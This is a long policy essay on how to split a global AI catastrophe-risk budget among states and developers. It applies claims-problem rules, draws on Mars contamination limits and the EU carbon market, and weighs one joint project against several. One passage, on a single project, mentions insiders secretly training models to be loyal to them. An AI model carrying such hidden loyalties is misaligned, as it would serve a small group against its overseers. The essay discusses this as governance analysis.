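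Giménez-Gómez and colleagues chose the Talmud rule because it was the only one of the four that satisfied all seven of their principles. They hoped that arguing about principles rather than tonnes would make it harder for countries to bias the result. But any government can work out its share under each rule in a few minutes and then argue for the principles that favour the rule it prefers.

They also concluded that the allocation favours developing countries. With a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes, that result comes from the claims rather than the rule, since Asia, Africa and Latin America would get 567 billion tonnes under the Talmud rule and 609 billion under the proportional rule.

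Their case for the Talmud rule wrongly treats consistency as a guarantee that a region can't change the result by dividing itself. Consistency is about claimants who leave with their shares. By the paper's own figures, if the rich countries split into two equal groups, their combined allocation would rise from 283 billion tonnes to 384 billion. Asia's allocation would drop to 233 billion, as would the combined allocation of Africa and Latin America.

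Two of the three researchers, working with another colleague, later reached a different answer. *The allocation of CO2 emissions as a claims problem* (Duro, Giménez-Gómez and Vilella, 2018) used five regions, less extreme forecasts, seven rules and twelve principles. The new list of principles included composition up and composition down, which the Talmud rule fails. It left out self-duality, claims truncation and minimal rights first, which had eliminated the Talmud rule's competitors two years earlier. Neither list is unreasonable, but if the choice of principles determines which rule wins, the dispute over shares becomes an equally unresolved dispute over principles.

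Composition was probably worth including, because the size of a carbon budget changes. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, 2026) puts the remaining budget for an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C at 170 billion tonnes, or about four years of current emissions.

Four of the seven rules satisfied all twelve principles, so Duro and colleagues compared the resulting allocations using measures of inequality and of how likely the regions were to accept them. They selected constrained equal awards and a compromise called the α-minimal rule. If the budget is large enough, the α-minimal rule gives every claimant as much as the smallest claim, then divides the rest in proportion to the unmet part of each claim. They thought large emitters might find this rule easier to accept. In the AI example, each developer would first get 10 units. The other 60 would go to A, B and C in proportion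 to 110, 70 and 30, for final shares of 41.4, 30, 18.6 and 10.

Duro and colleagues measure inequality between whole regions, so an equal division between Asia and Eastern Europe scores perfectly, although Asia has many times as many people. They advise caution about this but defend the comparison partly by arguing that the regions have similar land areas, which is a poor reason to give them similar amounts of carbon.

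The later data show how misleading "equal" can be. Duro, Giménez-Gómez and colleagues (2022), in *Allocating remaining carbon budgets and mitigation costs*, set a limit of 1,170 billion tonnes for 2018–50 against claims of 1,265 billion, including 579 billion from Asia and 359 billion from the rich countries. Applied directly to these claims, constrained equal awards gives each region its full claim up to a common ceiling. Only Asia's claim exceeds the ceiling, so Asia makes the entire cut of 95 billion tonnes and the rich countries give up nothing.

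That paper also estimates what each allocation would cost in national income and proposes versions of the rules that divide the economic loss instead of the tonnes. In the proportional version, every region keeps the same fraction of the income it would have had with its full claim. The paper mentions two other extensions, one that builds in equal shares per person and one for claims that change over time. These additions are sensible, but each brings back a question that the axioms were supposed to avoid, such as whether to count people, tonnes or money.

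### Is a developer's present risk a claim?

Schecter points out that the Talmud's two cases differ. The people holding the garment can't both be right about who owns it, but the creditors' claims are all valid. A creditor has a claim because she is owed something. Nobody owes A 120 units of catastrophic risk, just as the people downstream of a factory don't owe it the right to keep dumping waste in the river. The arguments that past use creates an entitlement are also weaker for AI than they were for carbon.

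One could instead treat present risk as a wrong and ask how much each developer must reduce it. Thomson notes that the same mathematics covers taxes and contributions to a shared project, so it applies here too. But treating risk as a wrong doesn't determine which rule to use. Cuts in proportion to risk reproduce grandfathering. Equal cuts leave the whole budget to A and B. Cutting the most dangerous developers down to a common level is the same as constrained equal awards, and takes 90 units from A, 50 from B, 10 from C and none from D.

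Order preservation, an axiom that both carbon studies include, raises a deeper problem. It requires that someone with a larger claim get at least as large a share, which is reasonable for debts. But if claims are present risk, it means that a more dangerous developer can never get less than a safer one. Anyone who accepts the axiom therefore rejects two of the main alternatives to grandfathering without considering the arguments for them. One makes shares rise with demonstrated safety, which gives A 33.5 units and B 50.2. The other gives risk to whoever produces the most benefit with it, which leaves A with nothing.

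### When developers state their own claims

Giménez-Gómez and colleagues count it as an advantage that countries could claim on any basis they liked, but a theorem by Ashlagi and others, which Zumer and colleagues describe, suggests that this freedom could lead to equal division. The theorem applies when claimants may ask for anything up to a common limit without penalty, and the rule hands out the whole budget, gives equal claims equal shares and never gives a larger claim a smaller share. In every equilibrium in which claimants don't randomise, each then gets an equal share, or the limit if that is smaller. In the AI example, all four developers could claim 100 units and get 25 each under any of the four rules, which would leave D with 15 more than it can use.

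The usual remedy is to demand evidence and punish false claims, but honest claimants then have to pay for evidence too. Zumer and colleagues work out when honesty is the best policy. The cost of proving one more true unit must be no more than the share it earns, and the cost of a false unit must be at least as much as the share it would earn. For the proportional rule, one more unit claimed earns

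*E* × (*C* − *cᵢ*) / *C*²

With enough variation in the claims, the gain from claiming another unit can be close to zero for one claimant and close to one for another. In the worst case, therefore, the proportional rule can't guarantee honesty if proof costs anything at all. In the AI example, with A's claim cut to 100 because the model allows none above the budget, claiming another unit earns A about 0.25 units and D about 0.42. At $100 million per unit, honesty would pay as long as proof cost less than $24 million per unit and a false claim cost at least $42 million per unit, which a regulator might be able to arrange.

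A relative of the Talmud rule guarantees honesty across the widest range of costs for proof and lying. With four claimants, it works if proof costs at most a quarter of a unit's value and lying costs at least three-quarters. With the same claims, it gives A 53.75 units, B 33.75, C 10 and D 2.5. Compared with grandfathering, it gives even more to A and less to D, the safest developer.

Penalties for lying also don't stop a developer from taking more risk to make a larger claim true. If A added 30 units of real risk before the division, it would gain 5.6 units under the proportional rule and 15 under constrained equal losses. It would gain nothing under the other two rules, but D could gain 15 units under either of them by adding the same amount of risk. None of the four rules therefore prevents developers from racing to build up their baselines.

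### When one developer's risk depends on another's

A creditor's loan stays the same size whatever happens to the other creditors, but one party's AI risk may depend on what the others do. Suppose that 30 of A's 120 units come from cutting corners to keep up with B. Once the budget slows B down, A has no reason to cut them, and its real claim is 90. The proportional shares would then be 40.9, 36.4, 18.2 and 4.5 instead of 48, 32, 16 and 4. If some of B's risk also came from racing A, the regulator would have to know the final shares before it could measure the claims used to calculate them.

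The regulator could try guessing the shares, estimating how the developers would respond, and repeating the calculation until the numbers stopped changing. That would need a model of how each company reacts to its rivals, and the companies would dispute every part of it. If risk that belongs to no single developer came to 10 units, the regulator would have only 90 to divide, and no axiom in the table would determine whose share to reduce.

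### Which claims, and in what units?

Claims could be based on something other than present risk, but these rules work badly with some alternatives. Suppose ten start-ups each need 20 units to build a model, and the regulator has 100. Their claims are equal, so all four rules give them 10 units each, and none can build a model. The regulator could instead adapt a rule of O'Neill's, which puts claimants in a random order, meets each claim in full until nothing is left, and averages the results over all possible orders. The average is again 10 units each, but if the regulator drew one order and skipped the averaging, five start-ups would get the 20 units they need, and all ten would have had the same chance.

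Claims based on benefit have another problem. Benefit is measured in points and the budget in units of risk, so the division can depend on the conversion rate. At one unit per point, the developers would claim 240, 400, 120 and 80, and constrained equal awards would give them 25 each. At a tenth of a unit per point, the claims would total only 84, so everyone would get their full claim and B would get five times as much as D. When claims exceed the budget, only the proportional rule avoids this problem, because it depends only on the ratios between claims.

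Population shows how much depends on the definition of a claim. Suppose the states claim 250 units in total, as much as the developers cause now, either in proportion to the risk created on their territory or in proportion to their people. X and W would get these shares:

| Rule | X, claims by risk | X, claims by population | W, claims by risk | W, claims by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 80 | 5 | 0 | 75 |
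| Equal awards | 50 | 12.5 | 0 | 40.6 |
| Equal losses | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Talmud | 75 | 6.3 | 0 | 68.8 |

X gets at least half of the budget under every rule if claims follow present risk, but never more than an eighth if they follow population. W gets nothing if claims follow present risk, whichever axioms it argues for, because its claim is then zero and none of these rules gives anyone more than they claim.

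Claimants would first have to agree on what counts as a claim. They could then use the axioms to choose among the columns of shares. They would have reason to avoid the Talmud rule if the budget were falling, and to prefer the proportional rule if control over mergers and splits were weak. But X and W would have strong reason to dispute what counts as a claim, because that affects the shares far more than the choice of rule does.

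## Should the budget pass through states before it reaches firms?

States can settle competing claims to the budget by treaty. Developers can't sign treaties, but each government controls its own developers through national law. So an international risk budget would probably use two-level allocation, in which the treaty divides the budget among states and each state licenses its developers to use parts of its share.

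Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, each government is responsible to the others for what its companies do in space, and must authorise and supervise them. Belfield proposes a similar system for AI, in which states regulate developers and an international agency checks the states. A world regulator could license companies directly, but only if governments first gave it the power to do so.

### The route can change the shares

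Suppose each developer claims the risk it causes now, and the budget is divided by constrained equal awards, which gives everyone the same amount up to what they claim. Dividing the budget among the states first gives Z its full claim of 10 units, Y its full 40 and X the remaining 50, which A and B split equally.

| Developer | Home state | Equal awards, direct | Equal awards, through states | Proportional, either route |
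|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 30 | 25 | 48 |
| B | X | 30 | 25 | 32 |
| C | Y | 30 | 40 | 16 |
| D | Z | 10 | 10 | 4 |

C gains 10 units only because it is the only firm in its state. It doesn't have to cut its risk, even though it creates twice as much risk as B for the same amount of use.

The proportional rule gives each firm the same share whether the budget goes to firms directly or through states, because merging claims doesn't change their combined share. With a budget of 100 units, the Talmud and equal-losses rules also give the same shares by both routes, but at other budgets they can differ. With 60 units, the Talmud rule gives firm C 18.3 directly and 20 through state Y. With 150 units, the equal-losses rule gives C 10 directly and nothing through Y.

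### A probability budget for Mars

The closest precedent for a divided risk budget comes from space exploration. In the 1960s scientists worried that microbes on a spacecraft might multiply on Mars and ruin the search for native life. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, responded by setting limits on the probability of contamination.

COSPAR's 1964 limits applied to each spacecraft. A lander had to have less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of carrying a single live organism, and an unsterilised craft flying past or orbiting a planet could have at most a 3-in-100,000 chance of hitting it by accident. COSPAR later limited the chance that all missions together would contaminate a planet to 1 in 1,000 over the period of exploration. This limit equals the 100 units in the AI example, but it covered about twenty years instead of one.

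Sources disagree about the dates. The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) dates the total cap to 1969, while Harrison and North's *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models* (1973) dates it to 1966. Two papers by space lawyers describe a tenfold reduction in the limit. Tennen's *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy* dates the reduction to 1969, and Sterns's *The Scientific/Legal Implications of Planetary Protection and Exobiology* (1999) dates it to 1978. But 1 in 1,000 is larger than 1 in 10,000, and the two figures limit different things, one the chance of a live microbe on a single lander and the other the chance of contaminating a planet.

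COSPAR gave each spacefaring nation a fraction of the total. The National Research Council mentions these fractions but does not say how large they were. In the United States, NASA's planetary quarantine officer divided the American share among planned missions. Contractors then decided how to keep each mission within its share, for example by aiming a passing craft slightly away from the planet, keeping an orbiter high or sterilising a lander. If a country had 40% of the total and planned eight equally risky landings, it could have allowed each landing a 1-in-20,000 chance of contaminating Mars.

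The officer had to guess how many missions there would be. A 1967 study expected 64 flights towards Mars by 2000, but only about 25 took place. Dividing a share by 64 would have made the limit on each mission more than twice as strict as it needed to be.

Countries also couldn't check one another's missions. In 1967 *Planetary Contamination II*, an article in *Science*, argued that no American precaution could reduce the probability of contamination below the level Soviet missions had already created. It proposed limiting the American contribution to a set fraction of the Soviet one, and relaxing American sterilisation if the Soviets wouldn't explain their own. This would have removed the fixed total, because the American limit would have risen whenever Soviet missions became less careful. An AI treaty without inspections would tempt states to ask for limits that rise with their rivals' risk.

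### How the Mars budget stopped working

The budget depended on a formula from the scientists Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman. If a mission is expected to release *m* live organisms, and each has a probability *P*g of multiplying and contaminating the planet, then

probability of contamination ≈ *m* × *P*g

Harrison and North objected that this treats each organism's fate as independent of the others'. With a *P*g of 1 in 10,000, releasing 1,000 organisms gives a risk of about 10%. But scientists were unsure about *P*g mostly because they were unsure about Mars. Suppose there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that Mars can support any microbe from Earth, and otherwise it supports none. Then releasing 1,000 organisms is no more dangerous than releasing one, and the risk is 1 in 10,000. Harrison and North thought the truth lay between these two cases.

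They compared this to dropping a drawing pin that can land in two ways, "heads" or "tails". Three people may all give heads an even chance on one drop and still disagree about the chance of ten heads in a row. Someone sure that the pin is fair puts it below 1 in 1,000. Someone sure that the pin always lands the same way, but not which way, puts it at 1 in 2, and someone with no idea how biased the pin is puts it at 1 in 11.

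Another kind of dependence could make the formula too optimistic. A large release of microbes might mean that the craft had crashed far from its target, perhaps near the poles, where water was more likely. Multiplying the average release by the average chance of growth would ignore this link between the two.

Their criticism concerned microbes on one mission, but the risks from AI developers may be linked in the same way. Suppose a flaw in a safety method that A and C both use accounts for 30 units of each one's risk, and that if the method fails, either developer alone would cause the catastrophe. Together they add 30 units, not 60, and closing one of them would not reduce that amount. X and Y could each correctly say that cutting its own developer's use of the method would be pointless unless the other did the same.

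The estimate of *P*g caused even more trouble. According to the National Research Council, published estimates varied by as much as a factor of ten billion between 1964 and 1978. After the Viking landers had studied Mars, a 1978 committee put *P*g below 1 in 10 billion for the surface outside the polar regions. A lander with an allocation of 1 in 10,000 could release one live organism on average if *P*g was also 1 in 10,000, but a million if *P*g was 1 in 10 billion. The new estimate therefore removed most of the constraint, even though the cap and the national fractions stayed the same.

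The 1978 committee had chosen its figure "reluctantly", because COSPAR's policy required one. The figures were subjective, and scientists kept arguing about them. NASA wanted simpler procedures with less mathematical modelling, and in 1982 it proposed replacing the probabilities with categories based on a mission's type and destination. COSPAR agreed in 1984 and dropped the overall cap. Under the later rules for Mars, a lander that isn't looking for life may carry about 300,000 bacterial spores, the level on Viking before it was sterilised.

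Counting spores is much easier than estimating a probability. But a limit on each lander doesn't cap the total number of spores across all landers, just as a threshold for each AI developer doesn't cap the total risk from all developers.

The total cap lasted less than twenty years, even though governments ran the missions and few profits were at stake. NASA's officer divided a share among NASA's own projects, while an official in X would have to choose between A and B, which could sue. Tennen points out that COSPAR's limits also had no legal force. The Outer Space Treaty only required states to avoid "harmful contamination". An AI treaty should fix the method of estimating risk as well as the shares. Otherwise, X could cut its estimates by a factor of ten and let its developers do ten times as much within the same share.

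### When each government wrote its own plan

COSPAR set a total and then divided it, but the European Union did the reverse when it started its carbon market. For 2005–07 and again for 2008–12, each member state wrote a national allocation plan that set a total for its own plants and a number of allowances for each one. The European Commission could reject a plan, but the EU's cap was the sum of the national totals in the plans it approved.

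Each government had a reason to be generous, because extra allowances helped its own factories while the resulting pollution and lower carbon price affected everyone. Governments also relied on growth forecasts that came partly from the companies asking for allowances. They were usually stricter with power stations, which had little foreign competition, than with manufacturers.

In 2005 plants received about 2.09 billion allowances and emitted about 2.01 billion tonnes, which left a surplus of 4%. Britain gave its plants about 15% fewer allowances than they needed, while France gave its plants about 15% more. When governments published the emissions figures in spring 2006, the price of an allowance fell within a few weeks from about €30 to less than half that. By the end of 2007 it was a few cents, because companies couldn't save these allowances for the next period.

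The Commission was tougher the second time and cut the proposed totals by about 10%. Poland asked for 284.6 million allowances a year and got 208.5 million, while Estonia asked for 24.4 million and got 12.7 million. Both sued, and in 2009 an EU court ruled that the Commission had exceeded its powers by imposing its own figures. From 2013, the EU replaced national plans with a single cap, which at first fell by 1.74% a year. A recession and imported carbon credits had meanwhile created another large surplus, so national favouritism was not the only problem.

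A treaty on AI risk should therefore fix the total and the national shares before any government writes a plan for its developers. If X, Y and Z each proposed a responsible-looking cut of 20%, the total would still be 200 units. The treaty body could scale every plan down to fit the budget, but governments that expected this would ask for more at the start. Europe also found its mistake after one year because it could count tonnes of carbon dioxide, whereas governments that handed out too much AI risk might see no sign of it until a catastrophe.

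### Which state does a developer belong to?

A factory stands in one country, but an AI developer can have its headquarters in one, train models in another and serve customers from a third. The treaty therefore has to specify which country's share of the risk budget the developer uses. If it assigns risk to the country where the computers are, developers can gain by moving them.

Suppose A moves half its activity, along with 60 of its 120 units of risk, to data centres in W. Under constrained equal awards, W now gets 30 units, all of which go to A. X gets only 30, which A and B split. A has raised its share from 25 units to 45 without becoming safer, while B has dropped from 25 to 15 and C from 40 to 30. Under the proportional rule, A would have 48 units wherever it put its data centres.

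Counting all of a developer's risk in the state where its controlling company is based would prevent this, though A could still move its headquarters. The treaty could require a developer that moves to take its existing allocation with it, so the move wouldn't change anyone else's share. W could still inspect the data centres on its territory and refuse to host them. Space law lets several states share liability for one launch, which helps victims get compensation. But a budget needs one state to be responsible for each unit of risk, or it may count some units twice and miss others.

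### States that own or favour a developer

Once X has its 50 units, it can divide them as it likes. The units produce 250 points of benefit if X gives them all to B and 100 if it gives them all to A. X might still choose A because A supplies its army or because the government owns part of A. In the United Arab Emirates, the national security adviser chairs the AI company G42, so an official who had to cut G42's share would be taking units from a company chaired by one of the most powerful people in the government.

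Favouritism within a fixed national share mainly hurts the state's other developers and its own public. It endangers other countries when the government also measures the risk. If X reported A's 50 units of risk as 25, it could license another 25, and the actual world total would rise from 100 to 125. Other states therefore need a say in the measurements, even if they leave the choice between A and B to X.

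Countries may also differ in how well they can run such a system. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China is good at directing companies but poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. The United States has stronger legal institutions but finds it harder to direct companies quickly. If a treaty required quick direction of companies as well as audits and disclosure, each government would have to do something it does badly.

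### What "Plan A" would give each country

Friedman was criticising *AI 2040*, the most detailed recent proposal for an AI agreement between states. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. It describes a deal between the United States and China, called Plan A, that delays superintelligence until 2040. Plan A limits computing power and capability but does not set a budget for the probability of catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A 15% risk would use up 150 years of the budget in the AI example.

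Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a two-level plan in which each country would regulate its own companies and the other countries could verify what those companies are doing. Existing companies would go on training models under a ceiling on capability, which the United States and China would raise together. Other countries would join as observers with almost no vote. In return they would get access to the models, data centres on their territory and part of the wealth.

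Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives the plan's division of the world's computing power, and estimates that the total grows about ten-thousandfold between 2030 and 2040. Together these figures show how much each group's own computing power would grow:

| | Share before the deal | Share in 2040 | Growth in its own computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% | about 4,400 times |
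| China | 8% | 20% | about 25,000 times |
| Everyone else | 12% | 45% | about 37,500 times |

The starting figure for the United States is close to the actual figure. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the country in May 2025.

Under Plan A, the United States' share of computing power falls from 80% to 35%, but the amount it has still grows thousands of times over. A risk budget is a fixed total, so the same division would cut the United States from 80 units out of 100 to 35, which would be much harder to accept. Plan A's numbers are therefore weak evidence that governments would agree to divide a risk budget in the same way.

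The plan also caps the number of robots through tradable permits. The United States may have 80 million robots in 2032, and at about $200,000 each, their permits would be worth $16 trillion. A review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, finds no natural way to divide the robot cap between the United States and China. Equal numbers per person would reduce China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to caps based on the robots each country already has. The reviewer expects this to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

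If the deal breaks down, Plan A returns to something like grandfathered shares. The United States would have built its new data centres in Mongolia and China would have built its own in Canada, within easy reach of the rival, and each country would destroy the other's. Each would keep a stock of stored chips that matches its computing power before the deal. China's computing power would then fall from more than half that of the United States to a tenth. This protects the American lead, but Forethought points out that it also gives China a reason not to carry out its side of the destruction. A risk budget has no such reserve, because nobody can undo a risk that a developer has already run.

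National regulation is also a weak point. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian regulator, known for being lenient, that approves a local company's new training data. The company's model gets subtly smarter, and the published description leaves out too much for outsiders to see why. By the time American officials raise the matter, European and American companies have copied the method, and no government thinks it is worth a diplomatic fight. Under a risk budget, every state that let this happen could slightly exceed its share, and none would be the obvious offender.

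The plan includes little detail on how governments would settle such disputes. In a scene set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want a ban. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban that also covers the United States. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an agreement should replace this kind of bargaining with a procedure, especially when each side can destroy much of the other's economy. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to add, would welcome a better design, and still considered the plan a significant improvement on no deal.

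It would help if, by default, the old limits stayed in force and a new method stayed banned until the two governments agreed to allow the method or raise the ceiling. A disagreement would then delay the extra risk without either government having to threaten the other.

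## Should the whole budget go to one joint project?

Dividing the budget invites disputes, like the hypothetical one in *AI 2040* between American and Chinese regulators over a new training method. Governments could avoid many of these disputes by giving all 100 units to one joint project. Every government would then forbid frontier development anywhere else.

Giving the whole budget to one joint project would not change the limit on total risk. Four developers using 25 units each and one project using 100 units both create a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe a year. The argument for one project is that it would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could leave many of its units unused.

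### How racing makes teams less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this argument mathematically as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

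Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If they all choose the same *s*, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster if it would have won anyway, which costs ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

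*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams increases the risk because a team that will probably lose has less reason to care how safe its own AI would be, while its gain from cutting corners stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know more. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weak teams take the most risk. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins and chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so a narrow lead is dangerous. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

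| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 36% | 39% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A team without rivals gains nothing from a lower *s*, so it chooses complete safety and the risk is zero. But this result assumes that enough care removes all danger, whereas a real project could be as careful as possible and still fail.

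Having fewer teams isn't always safer, even in the model. If μ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 3.1% with four. Only weak teams skimp on safety in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when four teams compete than when two do.

The finding about information is a problem for a regulator, because publishing developers' test results would show them how close their rivals are. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to reach agreements. A risk budget also can't work without measurement. The model doesn't include a regulator, though. If a regulator could measure risk well and hold each developer to 25 units, racing couldn't push the total above 100, so the case for one project is strongest where shares would be hardest to enforce.

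### How much more care could one project afford?

Suppose each extra month of testing cuts a model's remaining risk by a tenth, and each of the four developers can spare two months before a rival overtakes it. Each developer's risk would fall from 25 units to just over 20, for a total of 81. A single project could test for an extra year and cut its risk from 100 units to 28, though everyone would get the benefits a year later.

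One project would also avoid building the same model four times. The hypothetical general model discussed earlier needed 18 units to build and 2 more for each use. If four developers each built one, that would take 72 units. The remaining 28 would give each developer 7, enough for three uses, so together they could support 12 uses with 96 units. A single project could support the same 12 uses with 42.

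### Who would own it?

Most of the published designs are for frontier AI in general or specifically for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the useful work people do. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, propose a European laboratory inspired by CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized powers to pool their computing power, researchers and data. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave AGI development to companies but open them to investors worldwide.

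| Design | Who would own or control it | Who would run it | Who would benefit most | Would it end rival projects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petropoulos and colleagues | EU and nearby states, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Programme directors, under a board of member states | Members and European industry | No |
| Belfield | The United States, allies and companies | Companies, with the US government as main decision-maker | The United States, then its partners | Perhaps, in its last stages |
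| Abecassis and colleagues | Mid-sized powers | Appointed leaders, under member states | Members, possibly in line with what they contribute | No |
| Bostrom | Shareholders anywhere | A company board, under the host government's rules | Shareholders, and governments through taxes | Only in the single-company version |

The European laboratory and the mid-sized powers' partnership would each add a frontier developer, which would make the budget harder to divide. If the new developer needed 20 units, the existing four would have to give up a total of 20 units.

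Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that their laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. It would fund outside researchers but keep sensitive work in-house. One board of independent experts would oversee its mission, and another would oversee decisions about scaling up and releasing systems. The European Commission already calls its own plans a "CERN for AI", but Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* says they fall far short of what Europe needs. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* reports a call for a public centre with its own treaty.

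The partnership of mid-sized powers has a better chance of finding researchers than of matching American spending. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They argue that the partnership would give its members influence even if it never led the field.

Belfield's partnership could eventually absorb its rivals. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to it first, and perhaps only to it, while other companies built smaller models or adapted the partnership's. Belfield compares this design with a private project and a purely national one, and ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostility and resisting misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. These rankings don't show how large the gaps are, so the allied partnership could be the best of the three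 and still have almost no chance of happening. The partnership would exclude China, because Belfield considers the risk of espionage too high.

Bostrom's design is closest to what exists now. Foreign governments could buy shares up to a limit, such as 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate the company but promise not to seize it. To make that promise believable, the company could put data centres abroad and install remote switches that shut down its computers unless enough countries keep sending a signal.

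Bostrom argues that a project owned by shareholders around the world would be fairer than a national one. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. An American national project would score 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because 95.8% of the world's people would have none. World share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92, which is an improvement but still extremely unequal. Bostrom suggests that charities and governments could buy shares for people too poor to invest.

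### The danger of putting everything in one place

The fullest comparison of one project with several is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought. Its main concern is that a single project would make it easier for a small group to seize power and keep it permanently. A company with strong rivals has to sell its best models to keep up, but a single project could keep its best models to itself. It would probably work closely with one government, leaving fewer independent institutions able to resist the project or the government. Someone inside could also secretly train the models to be loyal to them, and fewer outside experts would be able to find out.

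Even senior officials might not know what such a project was doing. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

A risk budget would not count the danger of a dictatorship built on AI, because a few humans would still be in control. Suppose that merging four developers cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from 100 units to 40 but created a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance (100 units) of permanent dictatorship. The budget would show an improvement of 60 units. For anyone who considered the dictatorship as bad as the catastrophe, the total would rise to 140.

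A project could have rules to limit this, such as one requiring it to let many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought doubts that such rules would hold once the project was very powerful, because its leaders could reverse them more easily than a company could escape competition.

The effect on theft is less clear. If each of four developers has a 5% chance a year of losing a model to thieves, the chance that at least one does is 18.5%. A single project could therefore have a 15% chance, three times that of any one developer, and theft would still be less likely. But thieves would try harder to rob a single project, and if they succeeded they would get the best model in the world, while a thief who broke into D might get a weaker one. Governments could also protect several companies at once.

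Giving the whole budget to one project also makes the total risk harder to estimate. Suppose the regulator's estimate for each project is typically off by half. If one project holds all 100 units, the typical error in the total is 50 units. If four developers hold 25 units each, independent errors partly cancel and the typical error falls to 25 units. This advantage disappears if the regulator makes the same mistake about all four.

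Rivals also check one another, as Kaplan did when he objected to OpenAI's perplexity limit. Competition can push companies to publish safety research or build more reliable products, which Forethought calls a race to the top.

Several developers are also likely to take several approaches to safety. Suppose four developers use different methods, each with an independent one-in-five chance of a hidden flaw. The chance that all four methods are flawed is 0.16%, but the chance that at least one is flawed is 59%. Variety helps if flaws show up first in small accidents, because everyone can then switch to a method that works. If the first sign of a flaw is a catastrophe, one flawed method is enough to cause it. A single laboratory could also try several methods, as the Centre for Future Generations recommends for the European one, but its managers could drop all except their favourite.

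### Would one Western project stop the race?

A single Western project would still have China as a rival. Combining American computing power might give the United States a longer lead and therefore more time to slow down when the work became dangerous. But Forethought expects China to respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal models. China might also blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. American politicians who had created the project to beat China would also find it hard to pause.

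In the four-developer example, suppose again that merging A and B cuts their combined risk from 200 units to 150. If Y responds by letting C's risk rise from 40 units to 100, the world total increases from 250 to 260.

The race model also suggests that merging companies does little good if it makes the remaining rivals twice as hostile. With μ at 2, replacing four teams with an enmity of 0.5 with two national teams with an enmity of 1 lowers the risk from 36% to 33% if each team knows only its own capability. If all capabilities are public, the risk rises from 39% to 42%.

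Forethought is very unsure whether one Western project would be good or bad, but its best guess is "probably net bad", because it would concentrate power. That guess depends on governments being able to regulate the race between Western companies and keep several sets of models secure. It also depends on Forethought's estimate that the danger from AI acting against human intentions is below 10%, which it says is lower than many others believe. Someone who thinks this danger is much greater, or who expects regulation to fail, could use the same analysis to support a single project.

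### Between one project and many

Governments could license two or three projects. Two projects would use 36 units to build their general models, while four would use 72, and each of the two could still expose the other's mistakes. The licences would need to expire and be open to newcomers, or they would protect whoever got them first. Forethought also suggests requiring the leading project to sell its rivals models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. This would stop the leader from getting too far ahead, but it would help the others race.

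A joint project could instead take on only the most dangerous work. It could train and test the underlying models, then let private companies adapt them and sell access. Belfield compares this to a plant that enriches uranium and sends low-enriched fuel to power stations that inspectors monitor. The comparison assumes that the central stage is the most dangerous. But if Kaplan is right that reinforcement learning is riskier than pretraining, the project would have to take on reinforcement learning too. If it needed 60 units of the budget for both stages, the regulator would still have to divide the other 40 among the companies.

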